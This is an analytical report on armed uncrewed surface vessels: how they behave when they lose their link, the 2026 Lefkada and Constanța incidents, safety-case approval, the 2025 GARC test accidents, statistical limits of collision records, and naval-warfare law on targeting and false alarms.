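A boat usually detects a lost link when a regular signal from the centre stops arriving. A timer then starts, and the fallback behaviour begins when it runs out. With a very short timer, the boat will stop at every brief dropout, perhaps in front of a ship. But a boat moving at 35 knots with a 30-second timer travels 540 metres before the fallback begins, and its software must be able to avoid traffic alone during that time.

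The table shows whom each fallback mainly endangers.

| Fallback behaviour | In a shipping lane | Near a coast | In a harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Crews of ships that cannot turn in time | Bathers, and whoever finds the boat ashore | People on ferries and moored boats |
| Hold position | Crews who must steer round it for hours | Fishermen with nets nearby | Crews trying to berth, and anyone who tries to tow it |
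| Return to base | Crews in lanes it has to cross again | People in small craft on the route home | The navy's own dock workers, if the charge is live |
| Continue the mission | Few people if the software avoids traffic well, anyone ahead if not | People in boats its sensors miss | People who have reached the target area since the last picture |
| Disable the charge | Crews who may still collide with it | Few people, though finders cannot tell it is safe | Few people, apart from those in its path |
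| Sink | Trawler crews who later net the explosives | Divers and trawler crews | Crews who hit the wreck, and divers who must clear it |

A boat that loses contact can disable its explosive charge as well as carrying out any of the other behaviours, and near civilians it should usually disable the charge first. A safe-and-arm device does this by blocking the path between the detonator and the main explosive. The military disadvantage is that an enemy may recover the boat intact. Sinking the boat prevents that in deep water, but in a harbour it leaves explosives on the bottom beside the quay.

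What a boat should do when it loses contact depends on where it is. In a shipping lane, a boat with good collision avoidance should usually continue to the edge before it stops. Off a beach, holding position keeps it away from bathers for as long as the fuel lasts. A navy could program a different fallback for each area, but the boat would need an accurate position, and whoever jams the link may also be transmitting false satellite signals. A boat inside a breakwater could then calculate that it is ten miles offshore. The program should therefore check the satellite position against radar and cameras before selecting a fallback, and disable the explosive charge if they don't match.

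The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026) adds that, without a support vessel nearby, nobody can repair a lost boat, and whoever finds it may learn its secrets. This happened in September 2022, when an unfamiliar black boat washed ashore near Sevastopol, weeks before Ukraine's first mass attack on the city. Russian forces photographed the boat, then took it out to sea and blew it up.

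### The boat in the cave

On 7 May 2026, Greek fishermen found a black uncrewed boat five or six metres long near Cape Doukato, at the south-western tip of Lefkada. Naval News' *Mystery USV Possibly Linked to Ukraine Found by Greek Fishermen* (2026) reports that it was in a sea cave with its engine running. A local resident said instead that the fishermen had their nets in the water when they noticed the boat circling near the lighthouse. They tied a rope to it and towed it to the port of Vassiliki, leaving its side compartments closed. In port the engine started again, and people feared the boat would hit the rocks or other vessels.

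Nobody has published who or what was steering. The circling could have come from a jammed rudder or from a fallback program that held the boat near a fixed point. Such a program would also explain the restart, since a boat towed miles from its assigned point would head back to it. If so, the fishermen triggered the danger by towing the boat, which is normal practice when a boat is adrift.

The boat had three cameras on the bow and what looked like a Starlink satellite terminal. Reports differ on how much explosive it carried. Nikolaos Spanos, a retired coastguard admiral, told Greek media that it held at least 300 kilograms, with the switches on its detonator containers set to "unsafe". The Maritime Executive reported the next day that army experts had found detonators but no explosives. Two days later, *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'* (Martin, 2026) cited a Greek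 military source who said there were explosives on board. DPA's *Sea drone packed with explosives strands on Greek holiday island* (2026) gave the amount as 100 kilograms, and Nyheter24's *Havsdrönare dök upp i Grekland* (2026) gave it as about 70. Greece called the vessel armed in its formal protest, so it probably carried explosives, though perhaps far less than Spanos said.

Officials first identified the drone found in a Greek cave as a Magura V3, a Ukrainian attack boat, with three detonators, according to the Miami Herald's *Greece investigating Ukrainian-made naval drone found in cave at island*. *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (Schrijver, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi thought it looked more like a Magura V5. In Covert Shores' *Ukrainian Surface Drone (USV) Found In Greek Cave*, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton instead identified it as a variant of another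 Ukrainian type, the Kozak Mamai, with a reshaped deck. Sutton's view deserves the most weight because he compared the hull with earlier photographs and discarded the many altered or AI-generated images.

All three types are Ukrainian, but a boat's type does not prove who launched it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine apologises to Greece over sea drone incident near Lefkada* (2026) reports that investigators at first also considered drug smuggling, and that Ukraine's foreign ministry said there was no evidence of a link to Ukrainian operators. The Greek general staff later concluded that the boat was Ukrainian and was meant to attack Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of sanctions, according to Радіо Свобода's *У МЗС України вибачилися перед Грецією через морський дрон біля Лефкади*. Greece has not said publicly where the boat started. The defence minister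 said it was recovered outside territorial waters, but the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing of diplomatic correspondents by the Spokesperson* (2026) placed it inside them, as any cave on the Greek coast would be.

Greece protested formally in Athens and Kyiv on 28 and 29 May, saying the boat had seriously endangered shipping and could have killed civilians. Ukraine apologised on 5 June. Its spokesperson attributed the incident to circumstances created by Russian aggression and said Ukraine would try to prevent a repeat (the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine apologizes to Greece over naval drone incident*). In July Greek warships were still patrolling the Ionian Sea for more such boats (Newsbomb's *Μετά τον εντοπισμό ουκρανικού drone στη Λευκάδα, πολεμικά πλοία περιπολούν στο Ιόνιο* (2026)).

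### The explosion at Constanța

On the day of the apology, another Ukrainian boat exploded in Constanța, Romania's main port. Ukraine had lost control of four explosive boats about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast the previous afternoon, according to *Ucraina a venit cu explicații pentru explozia dronei din Portul Constanța* (Pricop, 2026). *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Popescu, 2026) reports that Ukraine suspected Russian jamming.

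Port workers found one of the boats at about six in the morning, caught in a floating pollution barrier beside a pier used by rescue vessels and opposite a liquid bulk terminal (The Maritime Executive, *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta*, 2026). *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania's Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) gives the official timeline. Romanian officials contacted Ukraine, which confirmed at about 06:20 that four boats were missing. The boat at the pier exploded at 10:28, but the authorities did not alert residents until about 11:20. A merchant ship 145 kilometres away reported two more explosions, and the government said the fourth boat had blown up in international waters. Nobody was hurt.

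Romania's defence minister said Ukraine's warning allowed a timely evacuation, according to Dawn's *Drone explodes in Romanian port; Ukraine blames Russia* (2026). This fits Ernst's account, because the confirmation came four hours before the explosion. But Ukraine had known since the previous afternoon, and a call that evening would have given Romania the whole night to search.

The boat's engine was almost certainly running for much of the way, although Ukraine's navy said that the boat had drifted. To cover 250 kilometres between the afternoon and six the next morning, it must have averaged roughly 7 to 11 knots, which is faster than wind or current moves a boat. It may have been following its last command, steering by a false position or running a fallback program, but the public evidence does not show which. Coastal states that plan for slow, drifting wrecks may have much less warning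 than they expect.

ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) attributes the explosion to either a timer or a remote command. Romanian officials said the boat exploded while they were assessing it and making it safe (UNITED24 Media, 2026). A self-destruct timer keeps a boat out of enemy hands, but if a timer caused this explosion, it ran out in a civilian port. Several Ukrainian boats also drifted towards the coasts of Greece and Turkey in May (OSW, 2026).

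### Should lost boats become harmless, as mines must?

Governments faced a similar problem after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when drifting mines kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats. In 1907 they adopted Hague Convention VIII, which requires a free-floating contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. A state that stops watching its anchored mines must warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

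The convention binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent is a party to it. Russia never joined, so the convention does not apply as a treaty to the war in Ukraine. Lawyers widely regard its main limits on mines and torpedoes as customary law, but it is debatable whether those limits cover an explosive USV.

The argument for applying these rules is that they protect sailors who have no part in the war from weapons that nobody controls any longer, and an explosive boat with contact fuses and no link is such a weapon. The one-hour limit starts when control is lost, which a USV can detect for itself. At Constanța, the boat could still explode at least 16 hours after its operators lost it. The attacker also loses little by disarming a stray boat, because a boat wandering towards a neutral port has no military value there.

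The wording of the one-hour rule for mines is one argument against applying it to USVs. A navy lays a mine and leaves it, whereas a USV travels under command, and it is not an automatic contact mine if a person has to trigger the charge. A boat that has lost its link may also still be navigating correctly towards a lawful target, or may reconnect shortly after the hour ends. A strict one-hour limit could rule out long attacks in radio silence. It would also encourage jamming, since an enemy that blocked the link for an hour would disarm the whole force.

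The torpedo rule avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody steers a torpedo by radio for hours and the rule applies only after a miss. By analogy, a boat could stay armed on its approach but would have to disarm if it passed its target, left a defined area or ran beyond a set time. Whether it may attack without a person's approval is a separate question. The mine rule, which sets a simple time limit, is a better model for a boat that never had a fixed target.

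An armed boat can be made harmless without being destroyed. A safe-and-arm device can block the charge when the link fails and unblock it when an operator reconnects and sends an authenticated command. Jamming would then delay an attack without wasting the boat. A timed explosion is a poor substitute because the boat may be next to a fishing crew or a bomb disposal team when it goes off. States have not agreed that the 1907 rules require such safeguards for USVs, but a navy could adopt them now, along with a duty to tell nearby coastal states as soon as it loses an armed boat.

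## Testing a boat before it enters busy waters

Before a USV enters busy waters, somebody has to decide that its sensors, software, data link and fallback behaviour are good enough for those waters. The US Navy makes this decision for crewed ships in two parts, as Costello and Xu describe in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*. Builder's trials and acceptance trials test the ship against fixed standards, such as holding 32 knots for five minutes in a given sea state. Training groups then watch the crew at work, and senior officers judge whether the crew is competent. The captain has usually served for about 15 years and has passed courses, a written exam and an oral board. An officer on watch who is unsure what to do has standing orders to call the captain.

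A navy can test a USV's engine and hull as it would a crewed ship's, but it cannot examine the software with an oral board, and fully autonomous software has no one to call for help. Costello and Xu wrote in 2023 that the US Navy had no approved process for certifying such a boat to do a captain's work. Under remote operation, the method used for crewed ships still partly works because the navy can examine the operator.

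### An approval process in eight stages

Industries such as nuclear power and railways use a **safety case**, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A navy could build one for a USV in the following order.

| Stage | Evidence it should produce | What should halt progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the waters, traffic, weather and speeds | A chart and a list of limits | Traffic surveys that show conditions outside the limits |
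| 2. List the hazards | A cause, a safeguard and a responsible person for each hazard | A serious hazard with no safeguard |
| 3. Simulate | Results from thousands of encounters, including every failure | Failures that cluster in one kind of encounter |
| 4. Test the real hardware against simulated traffic | Response times, and behaviour when sensors or links fail | A late decision or an ignored stop command |
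| 5. Run trials on the water | Detection and passing distances from an independent observer | Results that differ from the simulation |
| 6. Release in stages | Hours, encounters and operator interventions at each stage | More interventions than the navy predicted |
| 7. Monitor | Records of near misses, faults and changes in traffic | A worsening trend |
| 8. Withdraw approval after a failure | A cause, a fix and repeats of the affected tests | A failure that nobody can explain |

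Suppose a navy wants to patrol outside a ferry port with a five-metre USV. It might limit the first stage to daylight, waves below 1.25 metres and speeds up to 12 knots. AIS records will cover the ferries but few of the fishing boats, so someone also has to spend time in the harbour and talk to the fishermen. The hazard list should cover the boat's whole life, including towing, refuelling and recovery by strangers. If the boat is armed, lawyers must also review the weapon.

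In the fourth stage, engineers connect the boat's own computer and controls to a simulator that feeds them false radar echoes and camera pictures. This can reveal faults that a pure simulation misses. For example, a program that takes 300 milliseconds to make a decision may appear to work perfectly in a simulator that pauses for it, but react too late on the boat.

The first release might be in a closed area with an escort, followed by daylight patrols with one operator per boat, then night patrols, and only later several boats per operator. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to tell why something went wrong. The navy should also decide in advance what will end a patrol programme, and give the authority to end it to someone who is not responsible for the delivery schedule. If one boat has a software fault, the navy should take every boat that runs the same software out of service.

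### What navies and classification societies already require

Classification societies are private organisations that check ships against technical rules. Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, and the Norwegian society DNV followed with a guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018. DNV asks the owner to describe the planned operation, analyse its risks and define a "minimum risk condition" that the ship enters when something fails. The MASS Code later took a similar approach. These documents mostly describe the argument an owner has to make, and do not set an acceptable collision rate. They do not bind a navy unless it adopts them.

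The US Navy's requirements are uneven. Congress required strict engine tests before the Navy could begin formal development of a large USV. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, reports four tests in which an engine plant ran for 720 hours without anyone touching it. NAVSEA also reports that in an earlier programme, Overlord, the Navy converted two commercial supply vessels and tested their autonomy for more than 600 hours, ending with a demonstration of the COLREGs.

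The Navy planned only six days at sea for the medium USVs it tested in 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*, two days were for perception, three for collision avoidance and safety, and one for a long mission. The collision-avoidance software therefore had three days of official tests, while an engine for a large USV had to run for 30 days. The Navy listed an emergency stop for remote operators as desirable but did not require it.

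Gassler and Trinque defended this pace in April 2026. They told the Senate subcommittee that commercial technology was mature enough to make government-funded prototypes unnecessary, and that a successful demonstration would make a company eligible for production orders without further competition. They also promised that uncrewed vessels would go through the same cycle of training, certification and deployment as the rest of the fleet, but they did not explain what certification would involve.

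The U.S. Navy (2026) sent vessels from seven companies to the tests. According to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic won orders for ten each, and Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines also met the terms of their agreements. Birdon, the seventh company, is in neither group. The announcement gives no scores or traffic densities, so it is poor evidence of how the ships would behave in a strait. CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that even a completed 2,500-mile voyage mainly demonstrates engineering, and that commanders must sail with the ships repeatedly to learn how to use them when communications degrade.

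### The accidents of June and July 2025

At 15:28 on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The GARC is an uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies, and this one had autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral and the software was off, because the plan was to switch the software on only well out to sea. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

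An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the GARC out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software steered to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but a rope tied it to the vessel towing it. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until it capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the GARC, which then turned back towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another towboat captain steered between them, and a third pulled the man out. The episode lasted three minutes, and the rescued captain declined medical attention.

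In July, during another Navy test off California, a boat built by Saronic stalled. According to Reuters, which obtained videos, officials were trying to fix a software fault when a GARC hit the boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as a Corsair from its appearance. It describes the GARC riding up on a wave just before the impact and apparently continuing on its course.

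The human cause is clearest in the June incident. The Navy's preliminary investigation found an "inadvertent command", but its spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a malfunction had produced it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Manson, the later safety investigation blamed the operator's mistake. But a single mistaken message should not be able to start a boat under tow, so whoever designed the lock shares the blame. In July, somebody presumably could have stopped the other boats while one lay dead in the water, but no public account identifies who had that job.

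A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents also involved communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy often combines one company's boat with another's software, which creates more opportunities for such faults.

In June, the software followed its 80-metre rule in a situation where the rule was dangerous. A hazard list that included towing might have caught this. In July, a software fault apparently stalled the Corsair, but it is unknown why the GARC hit it. The GARC's sensors may have missed the Corsair, its program may have ignored a detection, or a person may have been steering. The collision is therefore weak evidence about collision-avoidance software, but better evidence that the test was poorly controlled.

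### What changed afterwards

The Navy halted the June exercise and added safety procedures. According to Manson, engineers fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats prominently display which mode they were in. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. L3Harris stood by its product and said the dock operator was not its employee.

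The Navy also put its robotic systems under a single office later in 2025, but removed the office's head, Rebecca Gassler, in August 2026, eight months after her appointment (Barrett, 2026, *Navy removes the head of its drone program*). Frequent changes of leadership make it harder to keep an approval process consistent.

Later test results are mixed. HII says two of its small USVs completed government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions in December 2025, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). In early 2026, a failed test in the Middle East left a GARC inoperable, according to a source cited in a Reuters report that MarineLink carried.

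GAO published its audit of the Navy's robotic systems in June 2026, but it finished its fieldwork in March 2025, before both accidents. In a separate report on the testing of new ships, GAO found that the Navy had no cohesive plan for investing in digital test tools. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO also found staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. That finding concerns weapons in general, but it weakens the assumption that someone outside the project will catch a fault in a USV.

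### How little a clean record proves

A navy may point to thousands of hours without a collision. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time comes from

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

After 10,000 hours without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 3 per 10,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but that cannot be established from the record alone. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours, a navy needs about 300,000 hours without a collision, or about 474,000 hours in total if one occurs. If each of the 30 medium USVs on order spent 3,000 hours a year at sea, the fleet would take more than three years to reach 300,000 hours.

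Current records are much shorter. A Navy spokesman said in March 2026 that the GARC had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol in the Iran war, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if no GARC hit anything, the upper limit on the collision rate would be one every 150 hours. The average speed implied by these figures is about 5 knots, so they provide little evidence about fast runs. The spokesman did not say how much of the time a person was steering.

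Test hours in empty water are weak evidence that a boat is safe in busy water, because the boat meets few other vessels during them. Suppose a boat meets one vessel every ten hours in the open sea and completes 10,000 hours, or 1,000 encounters, without a collision. The 95% upper limit on its collision rate is then about 3 per 1,000 encounters. In a strait with five encounters an hour, that rate would mean a collision about every 67 hours. If the navy instead applied the open-sea limit per hour, the figure would be every 3,333 hours. Even the 67-hour figure assumes that encounters in the strait are as difficult as those in the open sea. A navy should therefore record encounters by type, visibility and mode of control.

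The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Thirty boats with the same software may all fail to detect the same kind of wooden skiff, and more hours of trials would not reveal this flaw if nobody uses such skiffs in the test area.

### Can simulation, near misses or proofs fill the gap?

A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at ten times real speed, can produce 300,000 hours of traffic in 30 hours. Simulation can also concentrate on difficult encounters, and Müller and colleagues found more rule violations with a deliberate search than with random traffic. But the resulting collision rate applies only to the simulated sea. If the simulator's skiffs are easier to detect than real ones, running it for longer reduces the statistical uncertainty without correcting the error. Engineers can check the simulator by repeating real encounters in it and comparing detection and passing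 distances. A close match gives them reason to trust it for similar encounters.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they give an earlier warning. Suppose a boat passes within 100 metres of another vessel 40 times in 10,000 hours. If one in 200 of these passes leads to a collision, the boat will have 2 collisions per 100,000 hours, but if one in 20 does, it will have 20. Nobody knows the right ratio for a new type of boat, and ratios from crewed shipping depend on how human crews react. The boat's log also omits near misses with vessels it never detected, so during trials an observer with separate radar and cameras has to count those.

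Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a design for one, always meets a written specification. Unlike testing, it can cover every case in the specification. Costello and Xu propose a five-part process: define what the COLREGs require, write a specification, verify it, turn it into a protocol for programmers, and evaluate the protocol. The software may choose its course freely until an encounter begins, and must then stay within the verified limits. Costello and Xu tried the protocol on scenarios the Navy uses to examine officers and on a fatal Navy collision, and they conclude that it would have prevented the collision.

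This is useful evidence about decision logic, but the process covers only two ships in sight of each other on the open ocean. Reconstructing a known accident is also an easier test than facing an unknown one. A proof about the steering logic doesn't help if the camera system misidentifies a skiff as a wave. The June accident also shows that a program can correctly follow a rule that is wrong for the situation. Proofs work best for smaller claims, such as that the boat can never enter autonomous mode while its lock is on.

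Together, these methods can support a limited approval sooner than 300,000 hours of sailing would, but they do not justify presenting an estimated collision rate for a crowded strait as a measured one.

### When the software changes

The hours a boat has sailed are evidence only about the software it was running at the time. If 30 boats each sail 250 hours a month and the manufacturer updates them monthly, each version runs for only 7,500 hours in total. But refusing updates would leave known faults in place.

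How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. A new colour on the operator's display should not affect how the boat detects skiffs, although it might affect how quickly the operator notices an alarm. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in encounters it used to handle well. After retraining, the navy should rerun all the simulations and recorded encounters, repeat the hardware tests, and return the boats to an earlier stage of release. The hours logged with the old version then serve as a source of difficult test cases for the new one.

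When the boat and its autonomy software come from different companies, an update to either can break the connection between them. The navy therefore needs to approve the combination and record which versions each boat carried each day. A new camera, a heavier payload or a different sea can also invalidate part of the safety case, even if the code stays the same.

### What to compare the boat with

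Crewed warships also collide. On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing busy water off Japan at night with a container ship on its starboard side. The destroyer should have given way, but the officer on watch neither turned in time nor called the captain, and seven sailors died in the collision. On 21 August, as USS *John S. McCain* approached the Singapore Strait, a sailor trying to transfer throttle control to another console accidentally transferred the steering as well. The crew thought they had lost steering and slowed only one of the two propellers. The ship swung into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision.

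Uncrewed boats are still open to the kind of error seen in the *McCain* collision. In both that collision and the GARC accident of June 2025, someone changed the mode of control by mistake, and the people in danger could not tell in time what had happened. After the collision, the Navy decided to replace the destroyers' touchscreen throttles with physical ones, and engineers similarly added a physical button to the GARC.

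American cruisers and destroyers had two fatal collisions in 2017. If about 85 of these ships each spent a third of the year under way, they sailed some 250,000 hours, so a rough rate for crewed ships is one fatal collision per 125,000 hours. With only two events, the 95% range runs from about one per 34,000 hours to one per million. It was also an exceptionally bad year, and many of those hours were in open ocean. The figure is useful for scale, but a USV in a ferry port should be compared with crewed vessels in the same port.

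The 2017 crews are also too low a standard because they were exhausted and undertrained. In September 2017, GAO reported that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. A fairer comparison is a rested crew with valid certifications, in a boat of similar size on the same patrol. The navy should also ask whether an aerial drone or a camera on shore could do the job without adding a boat to the traffic.

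Finally, when deciding whether to approve a USV for busy waters, the navy should compare the risk it poses to people outside the boat with the risk a destroyer poses to them, and count the sailors' lives it saves separately. All 17 people who died in the 2017 collisions were sailors aboard the destroyers. Because a USV has no crew, it could collide far more often than a destroyer and still have a lower total death toll.

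## Deciding what a boat may attack

A navy can approve a USV to patrol outside a ferry port without deciding what the boat may attack there. That decision starts from the law of naval warfare, and two expert manuals are the usual guides to that law. Lawyers and naval officers wrote the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which is in the online database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* followed in 2023, with a second edition in 2025.

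Neither manual binds states, and their aims differ. A 2023 article in Defense One complained that San Remo contains "numerous progressive statements" that do not match what states do, and that it was not written with uncrewed warships in mind. The Newport Manual, whose authors came from six countries, aims to restate only existing law. They revised the text after about forty people discussed it at a workshop in May 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual*. Where the two manuals differ, a commander who follows the stricter one is unlikely to break the law.

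### Who is protected at sea

The table follows San Remo and the 1949 Geneva Convention on the wounded and shipwrecked at sea.

| Vessel or people | Protection | Conduct that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Small coastal fishing boats | Exempt from attack | Working for the enemy's forces, refusing inspection, deliberately getting in the way |
| Enemy merchant ships | A navy may capture them, but may attack only those that are military objectives | Laying mines, carrying troops or military cargo, supplying warships, resisting a search |
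| Neutral merchant ships | A navy may search them on reasonable suspicion, and capture them for carrying contraband or running a blockade | Giving the enemy the same kinds of direct help, or clearly refusing to stop after a warning when under suspicion |
| Hospital ships | Exempt from attack and capture | Harmful acts outside their medical role, continued after a warning and time to comply |
| Crews who have surrendered or are in the water | Nobody may attack them | Fighting again |

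Under San Remo, a navy may attack an exempt vessel, such as a fishing boat, that has broken the conditions of its exemption only if the navy cannot divert, capture or otherwise control it. The violation must also be grave enough that the boat is, or can reasonably be assumed to be, a military objective, and the expected civilian harm must not be disproportionate. A fisherman who does not respond to a USV's radio order, perhaps because he has no radio, falls far short of this threshold.

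The exemption for fishing boats was already an established custom by 1900, when the US Supreme Court relied on it in *The Paquete Habana* to rule that the US Navy had wrongly captured two Cuban fishing boats. The exemption covers only small boats near the coast. A 60-metre trawler working far offshore is not exempt, but it is still a civilian ship, and a navy may not attack it unless it becomes a military objective.

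States disagree most about ships that help the enemy's economy. Doswald-Beck's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), the manual's published explanation, records that the drafters considered making merchant ships targets if they were integrated into the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort", a category that needed thorough discussion. The final definition instead requires an "effective contribution to military action". The United States still holds the wider view, under which a navy may attack exports that pay for a war. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* describes two tankers that were sailing empty to a Russian oil terminal when Ukraine attacked them. On the wider view, a navy could argue that the revenue from their next cargo was enough to make them targets, while the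 narrower view requires a closer link to the fighting. Sensors cannot settle which view to apply, so a government has to decide before its boats sail.

The newer manual also diverges from San Remo on the targeting of passenger ships, according to Fink (2025) in *The Newport Manual*. San Remo exempts these ships from attack as a class while they carry only civilians. The practical difference is small, because an ordinary ferry is a civilian object under either manual. The 1949 convention forbids hospital ships to use secret codes, but San Remo recommends letting them encrypt their messages. Software that treats encrypted radio traffic as a sign of hostility could therefore mark a hospital ship as suspect for following San Remo's advice.

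A crew can surrender by stopping the engines, lowering the flag or taking to the lifeboats. A remote operator might see these signs on camera, but software would need to be trained to recognize them, and very few images of such scenes exist. A one-way attack USV cannot take prisoners, but it must still turn away, because the duty to spare people who have surrendered does not depend on being able to capture them.

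### Visit and search without a boarding party

In war, a navy that suspects a merchant ship of carrying contraband may stop it outside neutral waters and send people aboard to examine its papers and cargo. This is called **visit and search**. The power traditionally belongs to warships, so a USV that does not qualify as one has no clear authority to order a freighter to stop.

Even a USV that qualifies has no crew to send aboard the ship. It can hail the ship, follow it, film its hull and relay questions from an officer ashore, but it cannot open a container or compare a sailor's face with a passport. Cargo documents sent by email would help, but a smuggler can forge them.

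The San Remo Manual gives military aircraft as well as warships the right of visit and search, although an aircraft can seldom put people on a moving deck. When a search at sea is impossible or unsafe, the manual allows a navy to divert the ship to a port or a safer area. A USV could begin an interception in the same way, and people on a crewed ship or in port could complete it.

A ship that resists search may lose its protection from attack. But the master of a freighter may mistake a small unmarked USV for a weapon and flee, so flight from a lone USV is poor evidence of resistance. A navy should have a crewed ship or an aircraft repeat the order to submit to search before it concludes that the ship is resisting.

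### The decision in seven steps

The San Remo Manual applies the duty to take precautions to everyone who plans, approves or carries out an attack. The table lists, in order, the steps for meeting that duty and the rules of distinction and proportionality.

| Step | What software can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Compare the hull, radar echo and AIS data with records, and report how close the match is | Weigh the match against other intelligence, and consider lookalikes and disguise |
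| 2. Confirm military status | Retrieve the ship's history and detect protective markings such as red crosses | Decide whether the ship is a military objective today |
| 3. Estimate civilian harm | Count the boats in view and model the reach of the blast | Allow for people nobody can see, and judge whether the harm would be excessive |
| 4. Warn if feasible | Send messages in several languages and record replies | Decide whether a warning is feasible and whether the crew understood it |
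| 5. Approve | Keep the weapon locked until it receives an authenticated order | Give the order, with its limits, and put a name to it |
| 6. Recheck | Compare new pictures with those used for approval | Decide whether a change matters |
| 7. Abort | Turn away on command or when a preset condition occurs | Order the abort, and choose the preset conditions beforehand |

In the second step, a cargo ship's status depends on its use, which may not be clear from its appearance. A ship that carried tanks in March may be carrying grain in April. An old record of military cargo is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove what the ship is doing now.

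Harm to civilians seems easier to estimate at sea than on land, and in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* Sparrow and Lucas (2016) accept that this is partly true. But they argue that proportionality is very difficult for machines to assess if it also includes environmental damage and enemy deaths, which they think ethics requires even if the law does not. Harbours also remove much of the sea's advantage, because dockers, ferry passengers and people living on boats may all be within reach of the blast.

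Lawyers also differ over how to count civilians who work aboard a lawful target. Lee (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of the Law of Naval Warfare*, contrasts modern humanitarian law, which assesses harm to individual civilians, with the older law of naval warfare, which assesses the vessel as a whole. Under the older law, twelve civilian sailors aboard a military supply ship might count for little. A commander who counts them can still attack if the military advantage is large enough, but has to consider the harm to them first.

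A person can recheck the target only while the link to the boat works. If the boat must run fully autonomously for the last 20 minutes, approval has to cover everything that could happen in that time. A ferry doing 15 knots travels five nautical miles in 20 minutes, so any ferry within that distance of the target when the link ends could be alongside it when the boat arrives. The commander must then either rely on a preset abort condition that the software can reliably detect or refuse approval.

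### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a USV watches 200 small craft, of which 4 are hostile. Its classifier is right 95% of the time about hostile boats and 95% of the time about innocent ones. It will flag 3.8 of the 4 hostile boats on average, but also 5% of the other 196, which is 9.8. The chance that a flagged boat is hostile is

(0.95 × 4) / (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 196) = 3.8 / 13.6 = 0.28

So the classifier flags about 14 boats, and about 10 of them are innocent. An officer who relied on the "95% accurate" figure to approve attacks on flagged boats would be wrong nearly three times in four.

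The cause is the low share of hostile boats, or **base rate**. With the same 4 hostile craft among 1,000 fishing boats, the classifier would flag about 54 boats, and only 7% of those would be hostile. For 95% of the flagged boats to be hostile in the original group of 200, the classifier would have to be right about innocent boats 99.9% of the time.

A second, independent check of equal accuracy would raise the 28% to 88%, but the two checks together would miss about one hostile boat in ten. Another picture from the same camera is hardly independent, however. If the software mistook a fisherman's boat for a hostile one because of its grey hull or tall aerial, it will probably do so again in the second picture. It will probably also do so the next morning when he returns to the same grounds, so the false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same few families.

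The flags are still useful for deciding where to look. The classifier clears about 186 boats, each with only about a one in 900 chance of being hostile. An operator can use the time saved to examine the 14 flagged boats, as long as she does not treat the flag itself as evidence. A navy could test whether she does by mixing some unflagged boats into the pictures she reviews without telling her which they are.

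Maritime militia make it harder to decide which fishing boats an autonomous vessel may attack. The law protects coastal fishing boats unless they are integrated into the enemy's naval force. China organises part of its fishing fleet to support its navy, and Kraska and Monti, in *China's Maritime Militia*, argue that this exploits a "seam in the law". They put the whole fishing fleet at nearly 200,000 vessels, most of which only fish.

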